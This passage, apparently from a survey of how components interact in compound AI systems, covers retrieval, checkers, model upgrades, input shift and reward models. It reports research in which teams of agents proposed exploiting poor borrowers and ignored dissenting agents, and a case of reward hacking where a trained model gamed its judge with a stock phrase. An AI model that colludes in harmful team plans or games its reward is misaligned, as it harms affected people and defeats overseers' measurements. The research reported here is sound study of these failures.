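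The benefit of pruning is more convincing. Across five sets of questions, with room for five passages, it raised average F1 from 0.288 to 0.322 and cut the writer's input from 837 tokens to 203. Sorting by information gain without discarding anything left F1 at 0.288. With room for one passage, pruning raised F1 from 0.221 to 0.312 and nearly halved the input, so the writer must often have received no passage at all. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from withholding bad passages. (The token counts leave out the extra runs needed to test every candidate.)

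Information gain is still a proxy for the system objective. It measures confidence, so a passage that states a falsehood plainly could score well. It also rates passages one at a time, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so the trial and its press summary in the supplement example could both pass.

Retrieving more passages can also raise the retriever's score but make the answer worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) increased the number of passages from two to five on 500 questions. The retriever found the right source 83.4% of the time with five passages, up from 72.6% with two, but average answer F1 peaked at 0.540 with three and fell to 0.426 with five. The model that wrote the answers was FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model with a limit of 512 input tokens, and the input averaged 470 tokens with five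 passages. Some of the drop may therefore come from a weak model rather than a poor objective.

### Passages that help one model and not another

Even a score for the whole set treats all readers alike. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a passage for a particular model as

accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it

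and call a passage useful to that model if the difference is positive. By this test, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence were useful to a given model on two of the question sets.

A passage can fail to help a model because the model can already answer the question without it or because the model can't make use of the text. Among human-approved passages, those that helped a model also had lower perplexity for it, meaning that the model assigned their wording a higher probability. This hints that a passage's usefulness depends partly on how readable it is for the model.

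The researchers then gave each model the passages that were useful to another. On the Google questions, Qwen3-8B answered 24.7% correctly with no passages and 67.3% with the human-approved ones. It answered 74.6% correctly with the passages that were useful to it, but 55.0% with those that were useful to Llama-3.1-8B. The 74.6% is a ceiling, because identifying those passages required knowing the right answers.

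The 55.0% probably overstates how much the two models differ in which passages they can use. Llama answers 36.2% of these questions correctly from memory, and under the definition, no passage counts as useful for a question it already answers correctly. Qwen presumably received no passages for those questions, whether or not it knew the answers. A fairer test would compare the models only on questions that neither can answer from memory.

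When the models had to choose passages without knowing the answers, they generally did best with a stronger model's choices rather than their own. Zhang and colleagues infer that current selection methods mostly detect general usefulness. Human-approved passages also usually worked second best, after the passages useful to that particular model. One retriever trained on human labels can therefore serve several writers fairly well, even if it isn't ideal for any of them.

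### Whether safety adds up

Developers also train language models to decline harmful requests and raise ethical concerns, and they mostly test this behavior one model at a time. A team of these models may be less careful than its members are individually.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks designed to set business goals against ethics. In ten of them, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, in scenarios based on US federal enforcement cases. In the other two, a software team builds either a news recommender that gets more views if it promotes misinformation or a policy for treating possible sepsis that costs less if it misses cases. The researchers gave each task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

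With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, ethics meant following the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on, and a language model graded proposals from 1 to 7. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on this scale, or 2.27 points higher when outright refusals, which earn a perfect ethics score, were excluded. Human raters who judged 74 proposals blind also scored single agents higher, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

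In one scenario, a bank wants more profit from borrowers who often extend their loans and pay late fees, many of them poor or from minority communities. A single agent refused and outlined a plan for responsible lending, but a team of agents proposed targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and added a plan for documenting compliance.

The transcripts suggest that this happens because a manager agent splits the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that only projects revenue or searches the web tends not to consider ethics. Agents with broader roles did object, but other agents ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. As with the cat pictures, the problem is how the outputs combine. Finding out which customers extend their loans is ordinary market research, but it becomes harmful when another agent uses the findings to design a product that exploits those customers.

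*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that safe components can make an unsafe system. If a forbidden goal requires two capabilities and two agents have one each, neither agent can reach the goal alone, but together they can. The proof rules out a general guarantee that combining safe components produces a safe system, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which the same agents speak can sharply change the outcome.

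It is less clear that the agents in such experiments were safe to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also argues that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to groups, but notes that none of the studies it discusses established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The same doubt applies to Shen and colleagues' work. If a model neglects ethical concerns when its task is narrow, testing it alone on narrow tasks might reveal that weakness.

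Their results with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 partly support this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, the team's ethics deficit shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, while single agents' scores barely changed. Across 90 versions of the consultancy, the deficit did not depend strongly on structure, size or roles. By the substitution test, the fault in the consultancy looks more like a weakness in the model than a coordination failure, although an arrangement the researchers didn't try might work better.

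GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but neither result is very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format.

In the news task, using Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by 0.213 each, so teams still scored 0.142 lower than single agents. Better training of the individual model made the team safer, but not as safe as one agent working alone.

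## How improving one component can make the whole system worse

Even when a component's training goal suits the system, getting better at that goal can make the system worse. The usual cause is entanglement: the best version of one component depends on how another behaves, errors included. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Their argument begins inside a single model with several inputs. If the values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others may shift too, and the same goes for training settings, sampling methods and nearly every other adjustment. ("Everything" is an exaggeration. In the tests of planners and coders described earlier, changing the coder hardly ever changed which planner was best.)

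One of their examples is a miscalibrated signal. Suppose the research assistant's retriever reports a confidence of 0.9 for passages that are relevant only 60% of the time. The assistant's developer noticed that these passages are mostly useful and set the writer to discard anything below 0.8. An update then corrects the retriever's confidence to 0.6, which is more accurate but causes the writer to discard every passage it receives. The damage lasts only until somebody notices and lowers the threshold to 0.5.

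A self-defeating improvement is harder to repair. Wu and colleagues, in *Fixes That Fail*, use the term for a change that improves a component on its own test and worsens a downstream one, even after the developer retrains everything downstream. Let ℓ be a component's error on its own fixed test, v and v′ the old and new upstream components, and w and w′ the downstream component as trained on the outputs of each. Then

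ℓ(v′) < ℓ(v), but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

Improving one model can make a system worse when the system combines several models' answers, as Sculley and colleagues point out. For example, three checkers might vote on whether a passage supports a sentence. Each is wrong about 20% of sentences, but no two are wrong about the same sentence, so the majority is always right. The developer then replaces the third checker with one that is wrong about only 10% of sentences, all of which the first checker also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong about that 10%. Counting the votes differently doesn't help, because when the second checker disagrees with the other two, it is wrong twice as often as it is right.

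### Corrections that produced worse captions

Nushi and colleagues found that correcting one component's output could make the final caption worse in the image-captioning system described earlier. In one case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" among the things in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the word, the caption got worse because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead.

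Correcting the objects in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting the activities lowered it to 57.1%. The language model could not always handle the correct activity, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The drop of seven captions in 1,000 could be due to chance, although raters also gave these captions lower marks for language and common sense. The result is also not strictly a self-defeating improvement, because nobody retrained the language model on the corrected lists.

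When workers corrected all three components, 86.9% of captions were satisfactory, a gain of 29.1 percentage points. This is close to the sum of the gains from correcting each component on its own, 27.5 points, even though some individual captions got worse.

### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues split the downstream component's error into terms to show how a better input can lead to a worse output. They compare four versions of the downstream model:

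- w*, the best conceivable model, with no restriction on what it receives
- w†, the best conceivable model that has to work from v's outputs
- w_H, the best model of the kind the developer uses, such as a linear classifier, working from the same outputs
- w, the model that training actually produces

The gap between w and w* is then the sum of three terms:

upstream error = error of w† − error of w*

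downstream approximation error = error of w_H − error of w†

downstream estimation error = error of w − error of w_H

A self-defeating improvement has to raise at least one of them. In this invented example, the new upstream component sends more useful information, but the system gets worse because the downstream model can't use it:

| | Old upstream component | New upstream component |
|---|---:|---:|
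| Error of w* | 5% | 5% |
| Error of w† | 12% | 10% |
| Error of w_H | 15% | 17% |
| Error of w | 18% | 20% |
| Upstream error | 7 points | 5 points |
| Approximation error | 3 points | 7 points |
| Estimation error | 3 points | 3 points |

Upstream error grows when the new outputs contain less of what the downstream task needs. This can happen when the upstream test penalizes the wrong mistakes, as relevance scores did in the supplement example, or concentrates on the wrong cases. An image model can get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, which is no use to a downstream component that identifies breeds. Wu and colleagues cite some training techniques that made networks more accurate on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) but less useful for other recognition tasks.

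Approximation error grows when the downstream model is too limited to exploit the better input. In one illustration, the upstream model predicts points on a plane and the downstream model divides them into two classes with a straight line. An improved upstream model predicts points closer to their true positions, but no straight line separates the classes there. A more flexible classifier would have benefited from the same change. Many language-model systems are an extreme case because their developers can't retrain the downstream writer. The existing writer is then the only model available, so everything it fails to exploit counts as approximation error.

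Estimation error grows when a good downstream model exists but is harder to find from the available data. In another illustration, the downstream model can learn a curved boundary but has only six labeled examples. After the upstream improvement, the correct curve is more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to find it.

When a system has two upstream components, u and v, the upstream error has two parts. The compatibility error is the part that would disappear if v were ideal for u, and the other part would remain even then. Replacing u changes which v is ideal, so the compatibility error can grow even if v stays the same.

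### Two poor detectors that make a perfect pair

The following example, modeled on one by Wu and colleagues, has four equally likely cases. Two detectors each label a case + or −, and a downstream rule receives only their labels.

| Case | True class | Detector v | Old detector u | New detector u |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | − | − | + | − |

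Detector v and the old u are each right half the time, which is no better than guessing. But they agree in cases 1 and 2 and disagree in cases 3 and 4, so predicting + when they agree and − when they disagree is always right.

The new u is right three times in four, but both detectors now output − in cases 2 and 4, although the true classes differ. No rule based on their outputs can classify both cases correctly, so even the best retrained rule is right only three times in four, no better than the new u alone.

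The developer could restore a perfect score by making v less accurate. If v output + in case 4, it would be right in only one of the four cases, but the detectors would again agree in cases 1 and 2 and disagree in cases 3 and 4. The entire loss is therefore compatibility error. A richer interface might also help. If the new u passed on a confidence score as well as a label, and the score was lower in case 2 than in case 4, a retrained rule could distinguish the two cases.

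Wu and colleagues concede that such examples look contrived, but they argue that related errors can arise when the components' targets depend on each other. For example, one model might predict whether a user clicks on an advertisement and another whether the user then buys the product. A user must click on the advertisement to buy through it, so the two models' errors are likely to be related.

### Better disparity estimates and worse car detection

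Wu and colleagues also tested the kind of system a self-driving car might use. Its first model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts sideways between the images. A fixed formula converts disparity into depth, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate models then find cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

They replaced a disparity model trained to minimize errors in depth with one trained to minimize errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on the new output, and the score for cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75. (The score is average precision, which rewards finding objects without false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100.)

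The likely reason is that depth is calculated by dividing a camera constant by the disparity, so the same disparity error changes the depth more for distant points. With a constant of 400, an estimate that is one pixel too low turns 10 meters (a disparity of 40 pixels) into 10.3, but 50 meters (8 pixels) into 57.1. Training on depth therefore concentrates on distant points, and most cars are fairly far away. The new model had lower disparity errors within 20 meters but higher ones beyond, so the error in the car detector's input grew.

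With the new disparity model, pedestrian detection got much worse for one of the two detector designs, Point-RCNN, and hardly changed for the other, Frustum PointNet. It should have improved for both, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the distant pedestrians in the training data, whose point clouds had become noisier and may have made the shape of a pedestrian harder to learn. They retrained the detectors without the pedestrians beyond 20 meters.

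| Pedestrian detector | Training data | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Point-RCNN | all distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Point-RCNN | within 20 meters | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | all distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Frustum PointNet | within 20 meters | 44.10 | 46.14 |

After this change, the new disparity model was better with both detectors, so the fault had been downstream. But the fix was incomplete for Point-RCNN, which recovered only to just below its original score, while Frustum PointNet finished about three points above its own.

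The effect on cars is also small. The score fell by 1.16 points, compared with a gap of 28 points between the original system and one given the true disparities. The study has no error bars, although the car score fell with both detector designs and on both measures. The study shows that improving one component can make a realistic system worse, but not that it usually does.

### Most improvements still help

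Wu and colleagues themselves say that improving an upstream model often improves the models downstream. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) build a method on this tendency. It picks the best language model for one component at a time, on the premise that improving a component usually improves the whole system. They acknowledge that the premise sometimes fails, but their method beat using any single model for all components, by 5 to 9 percentage points on four existing tasks.

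Their experiments also show that improving one component can have no visible effect on the system. In one artificial task, the first component finds a question in a long table and the second answers it. When GPT-4o mini filled both roles, replacing it in only one never raised the score, because the other component still failed. A system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet finding the questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro answering them was right every time, but a developer who tested one replacement at a time would have rejected both.

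Some improvements have side effects that offset part of the gain. According to *The Distracting Effect* (2025), the irrelevant passages that strong retrievers return are closer to the subject of the question than those from weak retrievers, so they mislead language models more. A strong retriever presumably also returns fewer irrelevant passages, so it may still be the better choice.

Repairing a pipeline at the wrong point can make it less accurate. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng et al., 2026) studied four-stage pipelines in which some stages could no longer see the original problem. When one interface lost information, all seven models tested became less accurate on a set of mathematics problems if the stage before the interface was shown the original problem. All seven did better if the stage after the interface was shown it instead.

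### Upgrading the language model

The most common way to improve a language-model system is to replace its model with a newer one. This usually helps, often a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding agent's score rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But the benefit depends on the harness, the software around a model that presents tools, manages the model's context and controls when it retries or stops. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. One reason, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), is that only some harnesses return errors in a form the model can use. This difference matters most for models that make many such errors.

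Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) report the clearest reversal in *AstaBench*, a set of tests for AI research assistants. They ran the same models in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and in Smolagents Coder, a more specialized agent that acts by writing code. The table gives average scores on three coding tests.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 46.2 | 55.0 | +8.8 |
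| Smolagents Coder | 39.6 | 30.9 | −8.7 |

The interaction is 17.5 points, with a 95% margin of about 12 points if the four scores' errors are independent, so it's unlikely to be chance. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, making it less adaptable to other arrangements.

The paper also reports that most of its own specialized agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its question-answering agent scored 85.9 with GPT-5 and 86.2 with Claude Sonnet 4, and its coding agent scored 13.5 with GPT-5 and 16.3 with GPT-4.1. Both differences are well within the margins of error. Smolagents Coder did better with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.1 (30.9 against 25.6), so a developer using it would have gained by upgrading from GPT-4.1.

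Upgrading the model behind a checker can also make the checker work less well. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade the relevance of passages from 0 to 3 and compared the results with human grades. They used two prompts, which they kept the same for every model. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly. EXAM asks how well the passage answers each question on a list, and the grade is derived from those results.

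When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with human grades fell from 55.80% to 35.63% under the UMBRELA prompt but rose from 38.95% to 45.06% under EXAM. GPT-4o mini with UMBRELA, the simpler prompt, still had the highest agreement. Under UMBRELA, the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones fell only from 0.609 to 0.557, which suggests that much of the lost agreement came from a shift in the model's boundaries between grades. Recalibration might fix this.

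Average scores can hide how many individual judgments change. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% for this upgrade under UMBRELA. That must be a share of all judgments, because losing 28% of the old model's correct ones would not explain a fall of about 20 points. If so, the new model was wrong on about half of the judgments the old model got right. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, agreement rose by more than half, but 6.7% of judgments still went from right to wrong.

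Harness features built to compensate for a weak model can become a burden when a stronger model replaces it. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said such features "turned into shackles" once the model got stronger. More often they become less valuable. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a harness with more tools beat a minimal one by 10.40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.47 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5.60 with Claude 4 Opus. Much of this decline may reflect less room to improve, because the later models failed fewer tasks with the minimal harness. As a share of those failures, the gains were 22%, 21% and 17%.

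Some newer models may also be less sensitive to the system around them. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its own model performed robustly in eight configurations from six harness families.

### Changing models in the middle of a task

Some systems switch between a cheap and an expensive model as they work. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied what happens when the new model continues from the old one's history. Their agents did shopping, travel planning and web search tasks in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

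A strong model that took over from a weak one generally did worse than if it had done the whole job, even counting only the tasks after the switch. This was partly because the weak model left more mistakes behind, but the pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures before the switch. The strong model also behaved more like the weak one. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and verified its choices more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but when it continued from the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely.

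Replacing the small model's history with a summary at the switch raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score with its own history. When the small model took over from the larger one, it did better with the full history, scoring 28.6 compared with 14.7 with a summary. Choi and colleagues therefore propose summarizing the weaker model's work and keeping the stronger model's in full. When models switched repeatedly, this generally did better than passing on everything.

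### Making updates safer

The simplest protection is to keep using the old version until the new one has passed its tests, as Sculley and colleagues advise. When the component is a language model from an outside provider, this works only until the provider withdraws the old version. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products that has to move to a new model roughly every 12 months. In the open-source applications studied in *When the Model Retires* (2026), four in five moves away from retired models came after the old model had stopped responding.

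*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups, recommends rerunning the whole evaluation after every model change. Ideally, the comparison should use a prompt adapted to the new model, which may perform worse than it could with a prompt written for the old one. The comparison should also cover individual cases, because the average can improve even when new failures appear in cases that matter.

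Developers can also maintain different setups for different models. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, finds that OpenCode gives GPT models one format for editing files and other models another. OpenAI's Codex receives its instructions for each model from a server, so OpenAI can adjust them on the day it releases a new model. Independent developers can also write instructions for each model, but they can't prepare them while the provider is training it.

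Other methods change the update itself. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a component's outputs, so that a confidence of 0.8 means the same thing before and after an update. They also mention positive-congruent training, which discourages a new model from making errors that its predecessor did not make. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates replacing selected inner layers of an updated model, without retraining, to restore abilities the update damaged.

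Preserving the old model's correct answers would prevent many of the failures Yu and colleagues counted, but it can't rule out self-defeating improvements. In the four-case example, the new detector is right in every case where the old one was right, and in one more. The downstream rule fails because it depended on the mistake the update corrected.

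## Components that meet inputs unlike their training data

Changing one component also changes the inputs to neighboring components. Input shift occurs when a component's inputs in the system are distributed differently from those in its training data. Retraining the component on the new inputs can often repair the damage from input shift, but not the damage from a self-defeating improvement.

Suppose the research assistant's writer learned from passages that people had picked by hand. It gets 4% of answers wrong when every passage is on topic and 30% wrong when one is not. Off-topic passages turn up in 5% of its test questions, but the real retriever supplies one for half of all questions:

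error on the writer's own test = 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

error in the system = 0.50 × 4% + 0.50 × 30% = 17%

The writer may do badly with off-topic passages because it has rarely seen them, or because they make any question harder. If training on such passages would cut its error rate on them from 30% to 20%, the system's error would fall by five points, to 12%. Those five points are a coordination failure, since tuning the writer to its retriever would avoid them. Many experiments on input shift don't separate this kind of error from the remaining error, which has other causes.

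When components run in a loop, a component's outputs also affect its own later inputs. If the planner writes a clumsy query, the retriever returns useless passages, which become part of the planner's input when it chooses its next query. Librarians rarely write clumsy queries, so a planner trained on their searches has few examples of such inputs in its training data.

### How an imitator's mistakes compound

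The classical analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

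imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

If mistakes did not affect later steps, the extra loss would be at most Tε. The second factor of T comes from the worst case. Because ε is an average over all T steps, the mistakes could all fall on the first step, which would then go wrong with probability Tε. If the imitator never recovers, such a mistake adds a loss of up to T. With 10 steps and an average error rate of 1%, the imitator would have a 10% chance of losing 10, or 1 on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

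Mistakes spread evenly over the steps do less damage, but the total still grows much faster than the length of the task. The third column below is based on a 1% chance of error at each step until the first mistake, after which every step is wrong.

| Steps | Expected mistakes with no aftermath | Expected mistakes if the first ruins the rest | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
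| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the mistakes. Reliability drops sharply after a mistake because the imitator is then in a situation the expert never demonstrated, whereas in the simple compounding described earlier, each step stayed 95% reliable regardless of how earlier steps went.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains an imitator on the expert's runs, lets it act, and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The developer adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new imitator on the combined data, and repeats the process. At the end, the developer keeps the imitator that does best on held-out data.

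This can remove the extra factor of T. Let ε now be the error rate in situations that the learner's own behavior produces. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 3, compared with 100 under the earlier bound.

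The improvement depends on u being small, which it is when the expert could recover within a few steps. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs, even an expert can't recover, so u may be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert who can label the situations the learner encounters. Its guarantee assumes a strongly convex training loss and enough rounds of data collection, with the number needed growing roughly in proportion to u × T.

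The two error rates aren't interchangeable either. The learner now has to handle situations that the expert would never have caused, so its ε may be higher. If ε is 4%, the bound in the example rises from 3 to 12. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where their learners had only image features as input.

### Training AgentFlow's planner inside the system

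Such mistakes can compound in AgentFlow because it runs in a loop. At each turn, the planner reads the question, a list of tools and a shared memory, then writes a subgoal and chooses a tool. The tools are Google search, Wikipedia search, a web-page reader, a Python interpreter and a plain language model. If the verifier doesn't then end the loop, a fixed rule adds the tool's result to the memory, so after a poor choice the planner has a worse record to work from on its next turn.

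As described earlier, training the planner to imitate GPT-4o's recorded runs cut the system's average score from 38.5% to 19.5%, while training it by reinforcement learning inside the running system raised the score to 55.7%. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, the system scored 31% with the untrained planner, 7% with the planner trained by imitation and 53% with the planner trained by reinforcement learning. Some test sets are small. The mathematics contest AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 16.7% to 40.0% on it means seven more problems solved.

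The reinforcement learning method, Flow-GRPO, runs the whole system eight times on each question. GPT-4o compares each final answer with a reference answer and scores it 1 if correct and 0 if not. Flow-GRPO then standardizes the rewards within the group, as ordinary GRPO does, and assigns each run's standardized reward to every turn in that run. If two of the eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every turn in the successful runs gets +1.73 and every turn in the others gets −0.58. A useless search in a successful run therefore gets the same credit as a useful one, but over many runs the useful searches should appear more often among the successes. Flow-GRPO also limits how far each update can move the planner and penalizes drift from the original model.

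Li and colleagues prove that this objective equals an average of single-turn objectives over the situations that the planner's own behavior produces. The method resembles DAgger in this respect, but it doesn't need an expert to say what the planner should have done.

After training, the planner also chose different tools. On medical exam questions, Google's share of tool calls fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while Wikipedia search, previously unused, rose to 59.8%. But on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Google use rose by 42%.

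### What else could explain the collapse

GPT-4o did better as the planner than the untrained small model did. Its plans therefore suited the system, and the problem was how the small model learned from them.

Input shift is a plausible explanation, since GPT-4o's runs would contain few of the mistakes that a 7-billion-parameter planner makes. But the runs may be too short for mistakes to compound much from turn to turn. When Li and colleagues tested different turn limits, the system averaged 2.67 turns on Game of 24 even with ten allowed, so the extra factor of T is only two or three. The imitation-trained planner may have taken more turns. Mistakes could also compound within a single plan, because each plan is a long series of tokens that depend on the ones before.

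Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, give another reason why imitation falls behind. An expert's correct solutions vary in length and style, and an imitator has to learn all of this variation from a limited number of examples, whereas a model that learns from checked outcomes only has to find solutions better than its own average. They prove that under certain conditions the performance gap between the two methods grows with the square root of the permitted output length. This would help explain why imitation did worse than reinforcement learning, but not why it left the planner 19 points worse than no training.

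Fine-tuning might also have damaged skills the small model already had, such as writing valid tool calls. One of Li and colleagues' baselines is weak evidence against this. When they fine-tuned the same small model on GPT-4o's reasoning and used it alone, its average score on search questions rose from 15.5% to 16.6%. However, that training used different text, and the task involved no tool calls.

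Reinforcement learning trained the planner on situations it reached itself and also changed its training objective. A DAgger-style experiment could separate the two effects. The developer would run the imitation-trained planner, have GPT-4o write a plan for each situation it reached, and retrain the planner on those plans. If the score recovered, input shift would be the likely cause. If it stayed low, the imitation objective or the small model's limits would look more important.

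Unfamiliar inputs don't always hurt. To save time, Li and colleagues allowed at most three turns per run in training, but the system did better with ten turns in testing than with three. The planner evidently coped with later turns that it had never practiced. (GPT-4o judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the 17.2-point gain could reflect learning what this judge accepts, although short factual answers leave little room for that.)

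*NEWTON* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentFlow's collapse as a reason to train its planner inside the running system. The planner directs a frozen video generator towards physically plausible scenes, and a frozen verifier scores the results. The share of videos that both matched the request and obeyed common-sense physics rose from 21.4% to 29.7% with LTX-Video as the generator, and from 30.7% to 37.4% with Veo-3.1. The system also adds physics tools and keeps the best-scoring of several attempts, so these gains can't be attributed to training the planner alone.

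### Checkers that face a different model

A checker's inputs change when a different model writes the drafts. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models judge answers from all 15. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems.

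In an invented example with these rejection rates, a weak writer gets 60 of 100 answers right and a strong one gets 70. The checker accepts 90% of right answers from either. It approves 54 right answers from the weak writer and about 13 of the 40 wrong ones, so 81% of the approved answers are right. From the strong writer, it approves 63 right answers and about 25 of the 30 wrong ones, so 72% of the approved answers are right.

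The reversal doesn't always happen. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the checker, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 led the 9-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points before checking, but by only 2.5 points afterwards.

Much of this effect probably arises because some errors are harder to spot, rather than because the text is unfamiliar. None of these models had been trained to check one particular writer's work. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

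Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a checker, a model that writes tests for proposed software fixes. Training rewarded tests that caught deliberately broken versions. The table shows the percentage of wrong fixes that the tests rejected, starting with the kinds of fault used in training.

| Source of the wrong fixes | Before training | After training | Gain |
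|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar kinds of artificial fault | 72 | 91 | 19 |
| New kinds of artificial fault | 64 | 84 | 20 |
| Faults from a model excluded from training | 58 | 79 | 21 |
| Natural mistakes by other systems | 51 | 74 | 23 |

The trained model declined from 91% to 74%, probably because the natural mistakes are harder to catch. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to the shift away from the training faults, since the software issues were the same throughout. But the untrained model, which had never practiced on any of these faults, declined more, by 21 points. The gain from training therefore grew slightly as the faults became less like those in training, whereas it would have shrunk if training had taught the model only the familiar faults.

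### Reward models and the models they train

Input shift is clearest when a checker's scores are used to train the model it checks. A reward model usually learns from people's comparisons of answers written by an early version of the language model. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward then keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stagnates or falls.

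They also prove that unlimited data from the early model may not solve the problem. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and training produces the approximation that works best on the early model's answers.

Reinforcement learning can make the shift worse by steering the trained model towards outputs that the reward model misjudges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall learning or make it collapse. In one of these studies, the judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

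In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one they kept updating on the language model's latest answers. The fixed one started out accurate but got worse during training, while the updated one improved. A reward model with extra training on 500,000 answers from other models also did worse than one that started as a copy of the language model. Cui and colleagues suspect that the copy suffered less from input shift. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a language model built from a different starting point.

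A fixed judge can remain reliable during training, at least for a while. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below a small language model's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, so the model never learned to inflate its reward. Longer training or a stronger model might still expose weaknesses in the judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training.

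### The cost of training on the system's own outputs

The obvious remedy is to train each component on the outputs it will receive from the others. For the research assistant, this means training the writer on the retriever's passages, mistakes included, and the checker on the writer's drafts. But it is difficult to get correct answers for these new inputs. DAgger needs an expert to label the inputs, and a reward model needs people to compare the new answers.

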